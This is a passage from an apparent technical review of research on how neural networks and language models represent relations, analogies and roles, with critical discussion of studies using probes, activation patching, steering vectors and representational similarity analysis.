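But GeoStruct may change more than the geometry. It uses the true context, response and outcome of every trial to decide which states to average. The context steps can only be parallel if the model's states differ consistently between contexts, which requires the model to infer the context from the preceding text. The objective could therefore teach the model to track the hidden variable, and the answers might improve because of that extra information, regardless of how it is arranged. The response labels could also give the model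 extra information, because they are the correct answers to the task.

A good control would apply the same penalty to one of the 31 splits with no named role in the task, or to conditions with shuffled labels. If inference improved just as much, the particular geometry of context would not be the cause. A second control would train a probe to read context from the states, and train the model to make context easier for the probe to read, without requiring parallel steps. If GeoStruct still produced more inference than this control at the same decoding accuracy, the case that the arrangement itself helps would be much stronger.

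## Matching structure between domains that lie far apart

Cross-condition generalisation and the parallelism score both test for one direction that has the same meaning in every domain. A network can lack such a direction and still represent two domains alike. The items of the two domains can lie far apart and differ along unrelated directions, yet keep the same arrangement among themselves, just as every town keeps the same neighbours when a second print of a map is hung sideways on another wall. Relation clusters don't show this shared arrangement. The states in this section mostly stand for single items, such as a person or a temperature, so what matters is an item's place among the others in its domain.

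### Two family trees in one network

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a small network on facts about two families, one English and one Italian. Each family has twelve people and the two trees have the same shape, so Christopher is married to Penelope just as Roberto is married to Maria. The network received a person and one of twelve relations, such as "aunt", and had to name the person related to the first in that way. Every person had a separate input unit, so all pairs of people were equally similar at the input and nothing there marked Roberto as Christopher's counterpart.

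*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) describes a network in which the first person's input passed through six hidden units. Three of these units came to encode nationality, generation and branch of the family, although the training data contained no such labels. The nationality unit encodes the domain, and the other two encode a person's place in the family tree, regardless of nationality. To the extent that the remaining three units also ignore nationality, each pair of counterparts in different trees differs by the same vector, so two such pairs form a parallelogram.

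Hinton explained why such a code helps. If one unit is active for old people and another for relations between people of the same age, such as "husband", a third unit can combine the two to make old people more likely answers. The same unit works for both families, so training on English marriages also improves the answers about Italian ones.

When Hinton left four facts out of training, the network usually completed them correctly. It did poorly when more than four were missing. Most sources count 104 facts in total, though Paccanaro and Hinton give 112.

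Melz (1992), in *Developing Microfeatures by Analogy*, had less success with the same design and a faster training algorithm. His network learned all the English facts and all but four of the Italian ones, then failed when tested on those four. A PCA plot showed the two families loosely separated, with little similarity between their arrangements. Melz then forced corresponding people in the two families to have equal weights into every hidden unit but one, which he reserved for nationality. The new network got all four facts right. Four facts are a tiny test, but the answers improved after Melz changed the arrangement, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The weakness is that a separate analogy program supplied the matches between people.

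### How shared structure arises without overlap

Hinton's two families shared their relation inputs, since "father" was the same unit for both. In *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland (2017) removed that overlap. In their simplest task, the network receives a letter and outputs the letters that can come before it. R can follow P and D, and L can follow P and S. The Greek letters have the same pattern, with ρ after π and δ, and λ after π and σ. The two alphabets have no inputs or outputs in common.

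The network's last step is a rectifier, which turns negative numbers into zero. About three quarters of the networks reached a solution like this one, shown before the rectifier:

| Output | Input R | Input L | Step from R to L | Input ρ | Input λ | Step from ρ to λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| π | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
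| δ | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| σ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The step from R to L is exactly the same as the step from ρ to λ. In the correct answers, which have zeros in place of the negative numbers, the two steps are at right angles. The network therefore added the parallel structure itself, in the negative numbers that the rectifier sets to zero.

The order of learning explains how this comes about. The networks first learned how often each output is active, then which outputs belong to which alphabet, and only then the differences within an alphabet. Just before that last stage, the network gives D and S a value of 0.5 each, for R and L alike. Its random starting weights make it likely that some hidden unit responds more to R and ρ than to L and λ. Training then strengthens that unit's connections to both D and δ, and weakens those to S and σ. If the unit shifts all four outputs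 by x when the input is R, the squared error is

2(0.5 − x)² + 2x²

The first term is the remaining error on D and S, and the second is the unwanted activity on δ and σ. The error falls from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.34 at x = 0.1, so sharing the unit helps at first. It reaches its minimum of 0.25 at x = 0.25 and can't fall further while the unit is shared. A linear network, which has no rectifier, has to abandon the shared structure to reduce the error further, and Lampinen and colleagues observed this. With a rectifier, the network can push the wrong alphabet's outputs to zero or below, where they add no error.

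Sharing also reduces the number of hidden units a network needs from three to two. The networks in the experiment had four, so they did not have to share.

Lampinen and colleagues retrained 100 networks on the family trees, this time with separate relation inputs for each family. They split each network's first-layer weights into independent patterns and tested whether counterparts were more alike in each pattern than they were after shuffling. The median network had four patterns that passed, and every network had at least one, whereas 54 per cent of networks would have had none by chance.

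The family trees also match if one is flipped left to right and its genders are swapped. Every network had at least three significant patterns when either match was counted, and the networks generally seemed to contain parts of both, so there may be no single correspondence to find. This analysis examined the networks' weights and did not test their answers to untrained facts. It shows how common shared structure is, but not how much it helps.

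### Learning to map one set onto another

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, studied a similar problem in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They took 20 made-up entities in two sets of ten. Every ordered pair in the first set received a relation, drawn at random from 10,000, and each pair of counterparts in the second set received the same one. The network learned three kinds of fact:

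- single steps, such as "entity 3 has relation r to entity 5"
- two steps in a row, where the network has to name the entity at the end
- mappings, where the network sees an entity from the first set and a special symbol f, and has to name its counterpart.

The team left a tenth of the two-step facts and a tenth of the mappings out of training. To complete a missing mapping, the network has to use the relations. If entity 3 has relation r to entity 5, then 3's counterpart has relation r to 5's counterpart. Each set has only 90 ordered pairs and there are 10,000 relations to draw from, so most of the relations in use belong to just one pair per set and can identify it.

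A network with one layer and one attention head first memorised the training facts, then solved new two-step questions, and finally completed the missing mappings. The published curves show this order clearly, but the test of analogy is small. The paper's definitions give ten mappings at the default size, so testing on a tenth of them covers one mapping per run, and the results are averages over three runs.

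To follow the geometry, Minegishi and colleagues used the *Dirichlet energy*, the sum of squared distances between counterparts:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers the network has learned for entity i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. In the invented example below, the first set contains a at (0, 0) and b at (4, 0), and their counterparts are a′ and b′. The table counts each pair once.

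| Arrangement | a′ | b′ | Step from a to a′ | Step from b to b′ | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, far apart | (0, 6) | (4, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | 36 + 36 = 72 |
| Matched, close | (0, 1) | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Close, unequal steps | (1, 0) | (4, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Swapped | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 1) | (−4, 1) | 17 + 17 = 34 |

Low energy means that counterparts are close together, not that their arrangements match. The first row of the table is a perfect parallelogram but has the highest energy, while the third has unequal steps and an energy of only 2. The energy also depends on the overall scale of the states, as other distances do.

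During training, the energy fell substantially before the network could complete the missing mappings. In runs with 1,000 relations, the network learned to complete them, and the energy rose again as it later lost that ability. This makes it less likely that the link is a coincidence, though both changes could have a common cause.

The network seems to apply the mapping by adding a vector. An attention head copies information about the source entity to the position of f, and the network adds f's own vector, so that

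target ≈ source + f

In the second row of the table, f would be (0, 1). Adding it to b gives (4, 1), the position of b′, even if the network had seen only the mapping from a to a′. To test this account, the team calculated the cosine similarity between f and the step from source to target. For the target, they used the vector that the output layer compares with the final state to score it. The similarity rose together with accuracy, and attention from f to the source tended to rise slightly earlier.

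### Conditions under which the mapping emerges

Analogy was much more fragile than two-step reasoning. It never appeared with only 100 relations, presumably because the same relation then describes many pairs and no longer identifies an entity's role. It also failed when 90 per cent of the mappings or too many of the single-step facts were missing. It appeared later with larger sets. Replacing some of the second set's relations with random ones reduced accuracy steadily.

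Weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training, made analogy emerge earlier at strengths of 0.01 and 0.1 but prevented it at 1, while two-step reasoning emerged at all three. Melz had also found that a little weight decay helped Hinton's network. Networks with 64 numbers per state almost never succeeded at analogy. Those with 128 or 256 succeeded more often, but success became less common again at 512. Some of this pattern may be noise, because there were so few test mappings. Deeper networks also did worse at first, but a better learning rate fixed this, so their failure was due to the training settings rather than depth.

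The task is easier than most real analogies because the special symbol f signals that a mapping is needed. In a version without f, the network saw three entities from one set and two from the other and had to supply the missing one. It could still learn this, but with lower accuracy.

### The same signs across the layers of language models

Minegishi and colleagues then looked for the same signs in Gemma 2, a family of open language models, using correspondences defined only in the prompt. In the prompt, item 1 has relation a to item 2 and relation b to item 3, while item 6 has relation a to item 4 and relation b to item 7. Item 1 corresponds to item 6, and the task is to find the item that corresponds to item 3. The smallest model gave the right answer, 7, a probability of 0.74.

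In the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the energy between counterparts fell in the later layers as the probability of the right answer rose. A PCA plot showed the two sets weakly aligned at layer 7 and clearly aligned at layer 21. The trend also held in Llama models, and in the larger Gemma model on 868 analogy questions in ordinary language.

This parallel with the small transformer is weaker than it appears. The formula doesn't correct for the overall spread of the states, which can change from layer to layer, so the energy would also fall if all the items moved closer together. Dividing the energy by the average squared distance between items that are not counterparts would show whether this explains the drop. The prompt also allows a shortcut, because 3 and 7 are the only items that directly follow the symbol b. The model's success also depended on notation. When the team replaced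 the relation and mapping symbols with ones like those in the synthetic task, the model preferred 6 to 7.

### Comparing differences within each domain

An added vector can only work if all counterparts are separated by roughly the same step. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, tested for a weaker kind of match that does without this. In another invented example, three water words and three temperatures have these states:

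| Water | State | Temperature | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| icy | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 °C | (0, 0, 5, 5) |
| warm | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 35 °C | (0, 0, 6, 5) |
| boiling | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 100 °C | (0, 0, 6, 6) |

Cowley and colleagues call the difference between two concepts in the same domain a *move*. The move from icy to warm is at right angles to the move from warm to boiling and at 45 degrees to the move from icy to boiling. The moves between the matching temperatures form the same angles. But every move between the water words is at right angles to every move between the temperatures, and the three steps from a word to its temperature all differ. The two domains have a *second-order match*, meaning that the similarities within one agree with the similarities within the other. The idea comes from Shepard and Chipman, who argued in 1970 that the mental image of a square need not be square, as long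 as it is closer to the image of a rectangle than to the image of a green flash.

The team computed one vector per concept by averaging a model's hidden states over texts that express the concept and subtracting the average over texts that don't. The concepts were 18 water words, such as "slush", "steam" and "boiling water", and every whole degree from −20 to 110 °C. The water texts contained no numerical temperatures, and the temperature texts contained no water words. The team arranged the words on three ladders from cold to hot, which gave 49 moves. They calculated the cosine distance between every pair of moves within each domain and took the Spearman rank correlation between the two tables of distances, as in representational similarity analysis (RSA).

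At layer 10 of gemma-2-2b-it, the correlation was 0.62. When the words were shuffled among the temperatures, it averaged 0.31 and exceeded 0.41 in 5 per cent of shuffles. The average is well above zero because moves that share an endpoint tend to be similar. If three concept vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles, the moves from the first and second to the third have a cosine of 0.5, whatever the concepts mean. Both tables contain this pattern in the same places, even after shuffling. The evidence for a match is therefore the gap between 0.62 and 0.31.

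Matching moves had a mean cosine of only 0.07, an angle of about 86 degrees, so the agreement doesn't come mainly from a shared "warmer" direction. The results for Fahrenheit were nearly identical. Agreement exceeded the shuffled baseline at all nine layers tested, including the first, where it was 0.56 against 0.34. Minegishi and colleagues, by contrast, found alignment in Gemma only in late layers. A likely reason is that the model learned about boiling water in training but had to infer their made-up correspondences from the prompt.

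Shuffling also destroys the order from cold to hot, which leaves open whether the match is about temperature. Any two ordered scales might have moves arranged in a similar way. Comparing the water words with another numerical scale, such as prices, would help test this. Another weakness is the quality of the temperature vectors. Adding a good concept vector to the hidden states should make a model write about the concept, but only 40 per cent of the Celsius vectors passed a modest threshold on this test at layer 10. But dropping the weakest vectors didn't change the result much.

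### Metaphors and professions

The team also tested three common metaphors. For "argument is war", they compared words such as "attack", "retreat" and "weapon" with "criticise", "back down" and "evidence". For "importance is size", the pairs ranged from "microscopic" and "trivial" to "colossal" and "momentous". For "ideas are food", one pair was "digest" and "comprehend". To keep every concept in its literal sense, the prompts that generated the texts ruled out figurative uses such as attacking an argument.

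All three metaphors beat their shuffled baselines at all four layers tested in Gemma. The first two, as well as temperature, also did so at every layer tested in two much larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B. "Argument is war" is especially useful evidence because its words don't form an ordered scale.

The result for "Ideas are food" was less robust. At layer 10 in Gemma, it lost significance when the team removed one pair, "swallow" and "accept", whose vectors had failed the writing test. It was significant at two of four layers in OLMo and at three in Qwen. Cowley and colleagues attribute this mainly to low statistical power.

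Matching failed most clearly for the professions. Each of the five professions had the same six roles, so doctor, patient and clinic match lawyer, client and law firm. This comes closest to analogy in Gentner's sense, since only the roles define the match. Only two of the ten pairs of professions beat their baselines at layer 10: medicine with dentistry (p = 0.003) and law with teaching (p = 0.012). After a standard correction for ten tests, only medicine with dentistry would remain significant.

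Cowley and colleagues suspect that professions are too similar for the test. The average cosine between concepts from different professions was between 0.70 and 0.78, compared with 0.84 to 0.87 within one profession, so other similarities may hide the effect of roles. The test is also weak with only six items. Of the 105 pairs of moves, 60 share an endpoint, which makes the shuffled correlations high and hard to exceed by much. Medicine and law had a correlation of 0.84, but about 15 per cent of shuffles had a correlation at least that high.

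The results are more positive on a simpler measure, the cosine between matching moves. For all ten pairs of professions, the cosines are between 0.25 and 0.55, higher than after shuffling. The step from doctor to patient, for instance, is partly parallel to the step from lawyer to client. The professions seem to share directions, which the earlier tests of parallelism would detect, even though most pairs fail the test for a shared arrangement. The metaphors also share some direction, with cosines that are low, from 0.07 to 0.25, but all above the shuffled range.

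### A shared offset and a shared arrangement

The mapping in Minegishi and colleagues' small transformer depends on a shared offset, which is the same step from every item to its counterpart. A shared offset guarantees a shared arrangement. If every counterpart equals the original item plus f, then f cancels in the difference between any two counterparts, so the moves between items are identical in both domains. Two domains can also share an arrangement without sharing an offset, as the water example shows. The professions' failure on the second-order test doesn't rule out an approximate shared offset.

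With a shared offset, a later layer can get from any item to its counterpart by adding one vector, and a single known pair is enough to determine that vector. As in the parallelogram, a readout trained in one domain will usually work in the other. With only a shared arrangement, a readout trained on water words could be useless for temperatures. In that case, cross-condition generalisation would be at chance and the parallelism score near zero, so the tests in the previous section would find no common code.

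The layer would then need a transformation that turns the directions of one domain into those of the other. In the water example, it would move the first two coordinates into the last two and add 5 to each. One known pair can't determine this transformation, because the layer also has to learn what each direction maps to. Attention heads contain learned matrices that could perform it, and Cowley and colleagues point to an earlier study of a counting task in which heads line up two distant curves before comparing positions on them. They have no evidence that any layer does this for the water words and metaphors.

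The existence of such a transformation would prove little by itself. If 18 word vectors are linearly independent, some linear transformation will map them to any 18 targets, including the wrong temperatures. For this reason, Cowley and colleagues did not fit one. A fitted transformation would be informative if it also worked for words left out of the fit.

A network can also represent counterparts in nearly the same way. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Feature Resemblance* that, in a simplified transformer, training on a shared property can make the internal vectors of two entities point in almost the same direction. A second property learned for one entity then carries over to the other without a mapping between them. The transfer fails if the network learns the second property before the similarity. This works when the answer is the same for both entities, as when both are birds, but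 it wouldn't suit the family trees, where Colin's sister and Alfonso's sister are different people.

Cowley and colleagues also chose for themselves which items match across domains, pairing icy water with 1 °C and "attack" with "criticise", then showed that these pairings fit better than random ones. That doesn't show that they fit best, or that the model could find them unaided. The family trees had two equally good matches, and testing only one would have missed part of what the networks had learned. Searching every pairing is impractical for larger domains, since twelve food words can be matched with twelve idea words in 479 million ways. The professions have only six roles, which can be matched in 720 ways, so it would be easy to check whether the intended match fits best.

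## Relation, wording and prompt format in language models

The 2019 puzzles varied the content that a relation applies to, for example by moving a progression from shape size to line colour. Researchers who study language models more often vary the language, layout or vocabulary of the prompt. Changing "hot → cold" from an open question to a multiple-choice question leaves both words and their relation unchanged, but the model now has to answer with a letter instead of a word. Its hidden state just before the answer has to reflect that difference somehow, much as the states in the puzzles had to reflect the target domain.

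Comparing antonyms for temperature, such as "hot" and "cold", with antonyms for size, such as "big" and "small", would come closer to testing the effect of domain. Prompts in this research usually mix words from many areas, such as "resistant" and "susceptible" with "posterior" and "anterior", so differences between domains average out. A representation of "antonym" that stays the same when the prompt format changes may therefore still not apply across domains.

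### Function vectors and concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues tested whether language models represent a relation the same way across prompt formats. Their seven relations are antonym, synonym, category (apple → fruit), cause and effect (rain → wet), translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each relation appears in open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language (usually French), and English multiple-choice prompts. A prompt gives a few worked examples and then a new word, without naming the relation. The team ran the 1,050 prompts through Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

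They used *activation patching* to find the attention heads that affect the answer. They first ran the model on clean prompts, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", and averaged each head's output. They then ran it on corrupted prompts, which pair the example answers with unrelated words, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", so the model has little reason to answer "dirty". They ran each corrupted prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from the clean prompts. If this raises the probability of "dirty" from 0.05 to 0.25, the head has an effect of 0.20. Most heads had almost no effect, but a few had a large one.

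A *function vector* is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads with the largest effects. Todd and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and showed that it can make a model perform a task when the prompt contains no examples. For instance, adding an antonym function vector while a model reads "fast:" makes it answer "slow". Some researchers have therefore treated function vectors as representations of the relation itself.

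A *concept vector* is also a sum of head outputs, but it uses the heads that scored highest for relation in Opiełka and colleagues' representational similarity analysis (RSA).

The function vectors grouped mainly by question type. In Llama 70B, vectors from prompts of the same type (open-ended or multiple-choice) had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same relation were almost at right angles. Concept vectors grouped by relation across all three formats, although some grouping by question type remained (average similarity 0.55).

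The two kinds of vector come from different heads at similar depths. In all four models, the top five heads for one kind included none of the top five for the other, and the top 20 shared at most four. The lists overlap more further down. In Llama 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the top 100 share 28, while two random lists of 100 would share about ten. Heads that affect the answer therefore encode the relation across formats more often than chance would predict.

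Two function vectors can also be nearly orthogonal and still share a component that identifies the relation, so orthogonality is weaker evidence against a shared code than it seems. Suppose the antonym vector is (10, 0, 1) for open-ended prompts and (0, 10, 1) for multiple choice, while the synonym vectors are (10, 0, −1) and (0, 10, −1). The two antonym vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.01 because the first two coordinates are large and depend on the format. But the third coordinate distinguishes antonym from synonym in both formats, so a probe that learned to use it on open-ended prompts would also classify the multiple-choice vectors correctly. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors contain no abstract code that is linearly accessible across formats. Testing that claim requires training a probe on one format and testing it on another, which the paper doesn't do.

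One of their own results suggests that the formats do share something. Patching head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right word by up to 0.23, so those outputs must contain information that the model can use in the open-ended format.

### Tests beyond the prompts that selected the heads

Choosing heads by RSA partly guarantees that the results will show grouping by relation. The team kept the few of Llama 70B's 5,120 heads that grouped the prompts best by relation, then plotted the similarities for the same prompts. Some grouping by relation would appear even if the differences between heads were mostly noise. Function vectors didn't have this advantage, because their heads were chosen for having the largest effects on the answer. The simplest remedy is to choose heads on half the prompts and measure the grouping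 on the other half.

The paper instead reports tests on new prompts. One adds multiple-choice questions whose options have no letters, so the model answers with a word. Concept vectors still grouped by relation, and function vectors still separated multiple choice from the other formats, so the answer letter can't be the only cause of that separation. This is a held-out test of the concept heads only if the team kept its original selection of heads, which the paper doesn't specify.

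Steering addresses the problem better. The team wrote new English prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two translations into French. Without steering, a model usually continues with a translation. The team added a vector to the hidden state at the last word and measured how much the probability of the other relation's answer rose. The table shows the largest changes, in percentage points, when Llama 70B had to complete "salty" and the vectors came from antonym prompts. Without steering, Llama 70B gave the start of the French word for "salty" a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" 2 per cent.

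| Format of the prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vectors evidently carried over the format of their original prompts, since "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet" and an opening bracket comes just before the answer letter in multiple-choice prompts. Across relations and models, function vectors steered more strongly when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. Steering from three different formats would be unlikely to push new prompts towards "sweet" if the grouping existed only because of a lucky choice of heads.

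Opiełka and colleagues tuned the steering strength and the number of heads on antonym prompts, so the results for other relations are a stricter test. They also steered the model with vectors from different prompt formats and compared the full sets of next-word probabilities, which agreed more closely for concept vectors. Part of that agreement is due to concept vectors' weaker effects, because two vectors that change very little will leave the model with nearly the same probabilities.

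In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors from English antonym prompts raised the probability of the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The vectors seem to strengthen the antonym relation, while the prompt determines the language. But they had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so the relation may need to be present already.

The team also checked whether patching within a single format had favoured heads tied to that format. When they patched between formats in Llama 70B, they again found some of the function-vector heads and none of the top five concept heads. Patching into multiple-choice prompts had an effect of at most 0.02, so that part of the check is weak. The paper does not settle whether concept heads detect a relation that other heads then act on, or form a separate backup.

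An earlier study by the same team, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), came closer to testing relation against domain. It tested "previous" and "next" with familiar lists, such as days of the week, and with rows of letters or words in which the answer stood beside an asterisk. Concept vectors grouped by the particular list, or by whether the items were letters or words, rather than by "next" across these settings. By default, the team scored heads on verbal relations such as antonym, so other heads might still encode "next" in a general way.

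Even for verbal relations, the grouping depended on how many worked examples the prompt contained. Llama 70B's concept vectors grouped by format with one example and more by relation with two.

### Regions for related words

Worked examples show a model which relation matters. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) examined words in ordinary sentences, which do not prompt the model for a relation. They took nouns from SemCor, a collection of texts with word senses labelled by people, and used the dictionary database WordNet to find noun pairs for six relations.

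The question was whether the words related to a given target in one way, such as its hypernyms (broader terms), occupy their own region of the space. The region can move with the target, since the broader term for "robin" is "bird" but the broader term for "gym" is "building". For target w, related word v and relation r, the probe calculates

score = e(w)ᵀ W(r) e(v)

where e(w) and e(v) are the two hidden states and W(r) is a table of weights learned for that relation. For a fixed target, W(r) turns e(w) into an arrow, and the score depends on how far e(v) lies along it. The probe chooses the relation with the highest score, which divides the space around each target with flat boundaries.

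Cao and colleagues kept all forms of a test word out of training, so a probe trained on "leg" was never tested on "legs". They also dropped pairs from the same sentence, where the wording might reveal the relation. The table shows each probe's F1 score minus that of a probe trained on random vectors. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases the probe finds. ModernBERT is a masked model, which fills gaps using the words on both sides. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which also uses both sides, and Llama is a causal model, which reads only from left to right. fastText gives each word one fixed vector, regardless of the sentence.

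| Relation | Example | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | robin → bird | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Hyponymy | bird → robin | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Holonymy | leg → body | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Meronymy | body → leg | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonymy | coach → bus | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonymy | day → night | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
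| Unrelated | | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The models distinguish related words from unrelated ones better than they distinguish the relations from one another. The regions are clearest for the four relations in which order matters, but still only moderately distinct. The models mostly fail on synonymy and antonymy, and fastText slightly outperforms all three on antonymy. Cao and colleagues suggest that antonymy depends unusually heavily on the particular words, which a fixed vector represents well.

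The probe itself may also cause low scores. For Llama, each table of weights in the probe has nearly 17 million entries, while the data contain only 137 pairs of senses for antonymy. A probe that size could easily memorise the training pairs and miss a real pattern. A shortage of data explains the result for synonymy less well, because synonymy has 1,637 pairs and still scores well below holonymy, which has 353.

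The probes did worse on tests of a relation's logic. Swapping "robin" and "bird" should change the prediction from hypernymy to hyponymy. The score for getting both orders right, again after subtracting the random baseline, never exceeded 0.18. Another test trained probes only on direct pairs, such as robin and bird, then tested them on pairs linked by longer chains, such as robin and animal. Llama's score stayed above 0.10 for chains of up to six steps, then declined, and at nine steps it was below the baseline for hypernymy and hyponymy.

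Cao and colleagues compared how much word form and context matter by removing each in turn and training new probes. To remove word form, they masked the word in ModernBERT and LLaDA, and used the state of the preceding word in Llama. To remove context, they made each word attend either only to itself or equally to every word. Llama's hypernymy score fell by 0.17 without word form and by 0.06 without context. For recognising relations, context mattered more in ModernBERT and LLaDA. LLaDA's holonymy score, for example, fell by 0.03 without word form and by 0.15 without context. On the longer chains, word form generally mattered more in all three models.

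Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models learn, but Llama also has less context in this comparison. When the target is removed, Llama's state at the preceding word contains information only from the text before it, while the masked and diffusion models still have the text on both sides. Cutting their sentences off at the target would make the comparison fairer. The three models also differ in training data, and ModernBERT is much smaller than the others.

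These results are consistent with the clear groups of concept vectors. A model may represent "antonym" clearly when several examples require it, without having a fixed region for the antonyms of every noun it processes.

### Analogous stories and shared nouns

In stories, the surface factor is vocabulary. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, used 360 questions from the StoryAnalogy collection. Each has a source story, an analogous target story that shares few entities with the source, and a distractor that shares many nouns with the source but isn't analogous. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the target in both orders of presentation. Qwen2.5-14B was correct on 197 questions, Gemma-2-9B on 219 and Llama-2-13b on 150. Random guessing would get about 90 correct.

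Lee and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a source was paired with its target or its distractor. The probes used the output of each attention head at the last word. In Qwen, accuracy rose with depth and averaged 82.9 per cent in layers 20 to 30. Accuracy also peaked in the middle layers of Gemma, and somewhat earlier in Llama.

But the labels coincide with word overlap, so a probe could identify the distractors by detecting repeated nouns, without any information about relations. The original questions also contain two randomly chosen stories, which Lee and colleagues left out. Training probes to distinguish targets from those stories would at least remove the advantage of shared nouns, although an unrelated story could also differ from an analogous one in topic.

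A second measure is more convincing because shared nouns should weaken its result. Lee and colleagues counted pairs of words, one from each of two stories, that were each other's closest match by cosine similarity, such as "house" and "lungs". When Qwen answered correctly, the source story had more of these pairs with the target than with the distractor, especially in the middle layers. When it answered wrongly, the source had more pairs with the distractor in most layers. This is a correlation, and the questions Qwen answered correctly may differ in difficulty from those it answered wrongly.

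Lee and colleagues also traced failures in shorter analogies, such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". They kept only questions for which a model knew both facts but couldn't answer without the first pair. They then copied hidden states into a second prompt that asked the model to name the relation. Information about the people and books was available whether or not the original answer was right, but the relation "author of" was much harder to recover when the answer was wrong.

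Giving a model a better first pair, taken from an analogy it had solved with the same relation, corrected 32 to 38 per cent of its errors. In many of the remaining errors, the relation may have been available but not have reached the new item. Copying the state for the second item ("Jane Austen") into the position of "as" corrected another 26 to 38 per cent of them. This second figure is probably too high, because it comes from the best combination of source and destination layers, chosen using the same questions.

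### Order of mention

Word order can also be mistaken for a relation or a role. Suppose a prompt states that Alice eats an apple and Bob eats a pear, then asks what Bob eats. The model might retrieve the fact by Bob's name or by the fact's position in the list. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the hidden state after the question mainly encodes the position.

Zhou averaged the change in that state when the question switched from the first fact to the second, and called the result the ordinal vector. The proposed model is

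state = context + address of the fact + error

where every context has the same address for "first fact", the same address for "second fact", and so on. This is the parallelogram again, with position in place of relation and context in place of domain. If the names matter, reversing the facts should leave the step from the Alice question to the Bob question unchanged. If position matters, the step should reverse.

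| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the ordinal vector, new names | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Cosine between ordinal vectors for the two orders | −0.93 | −0.82 | −0.85 |
| Variance due to the question that position explains | 66% | 29% | 49% |
| Answers that moved to the intended fact | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |

The last row comes from lists of four facts with new names and foods. For example, adding the ordinal vector to a question about the first fact should make the model answer with the food from the second. Adding random vectors of the same length produced the expected food in at most 0.01 per cent of cases, which rules out a general disturbance of the model as the explanation.

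Other controls separate a fact's position from factors that usually vary with it. "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear" makes Carol the third name but puts her in the second fact. States for the question about Carol were closer to the average for second facts in at least 96 per cent of cases in all three models. Vectors from the question without the facts never moved the answer to the intended fact, and vectors from a list of names moved it there in under 4 per cent of cases. When filler text separated position from distance in words, the vector still followed position, most clearly in Qwen.

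Zhou also reports that the named person explains none of the variance across sets of names. That comparison is uninformative, because the third name in one set has nothing in common with the third name in another. A fairer test compares names within one set. In that test, the name adds at most 0.10 to the share of variance that position explains in the layers Zhou tested most.

The address also transfers between relations. A vector from sentences with "eats" worked nearly as well for five other relations once Zhou adjusted its length. For sentences such as "Alice loves Bob", the states also depended on whether the question asked for the person who loves or the person loved. Position and role together explained 65 to 82 per cent of the variance due to the question. This is closer to the strict sense of "explicit", in which a state records who fills which role.

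Position can therefore produce misleading groups in a study of relations. If every prompt gives a progression first and an OR second, the hidden states for questions about them may separate by relation only because they separate by position. Balancing the order would prevent this. The effect of position is less dependable outside short lists. In paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, the ordinal vector moved 44.5 per cent of answers to the intended fact in Qwen and 14 per cent in Llama.

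### Relation frames

Mazen Kobrosly, an independent researcher, looks for roles in how the hidden states of several words are arranged. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* calls the states of the words in a relation a relation frame, and measures its handedness. To do this, Kobrosly reduces the states to as many dimensions as there are words, lists them by role, and records the sign of their determinant. This sign depends on the order of the words, however many there are. For example, two words with states (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a determinant of 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1, and listing them in the opposite order gives −1.

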